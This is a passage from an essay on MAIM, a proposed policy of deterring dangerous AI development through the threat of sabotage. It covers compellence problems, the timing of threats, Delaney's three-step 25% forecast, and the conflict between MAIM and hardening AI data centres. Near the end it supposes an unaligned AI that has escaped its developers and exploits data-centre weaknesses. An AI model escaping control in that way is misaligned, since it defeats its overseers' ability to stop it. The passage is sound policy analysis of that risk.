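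The saboteur therefore has most of a compeller's problems. It has to specify what it is demanding, for example whether the rival must delete its best model or only stop training. It also has to promise not to race ahead while the rival waits. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to limit its own AI development if it were worried enough to attack American projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that American politicians might call any settlement a surrender to blackmail. They also cite a 2018 American policy document suggesting that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur.

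It is also hard for a state to know when to make the threat. Under the proposal, states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know whether its rival had done anything that justified sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a precise line is unnecessary, because nobody has specified exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has yet taken the grid down. They expect talks and small early acts of sabotage to make the limits clearer. This is plausible between governments that both want to avoid war, though a small act of sabotage meant as a warning could easily look like the start of a larger attack.

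Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are his judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the total would be about 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

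MAIM would be most useful before an unaligned AI existed, when it could discourage governments from risking the creation of one. After an AI had escaped, its developers could no longer comply with a demand to stop it. Threats would then have to influence the AI itself, which raises all the difficulties already described.

The policy also conflicts with the best way of protecting a guardian AI. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because states must be able to see and disrupt one another's work. But a guardian would also run in data centres, and an unaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses. Mazarr's alternative is for states to harden and disperse their AI systems while promising not to attack those of other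 countries. This would protect the guardian better, but it would also make a reckless project harder to stop. Governments could reduce this conflict by protecting the guardian and essential services as well as they can, while keeping the largest training projects open to inspection and easy to shut down.
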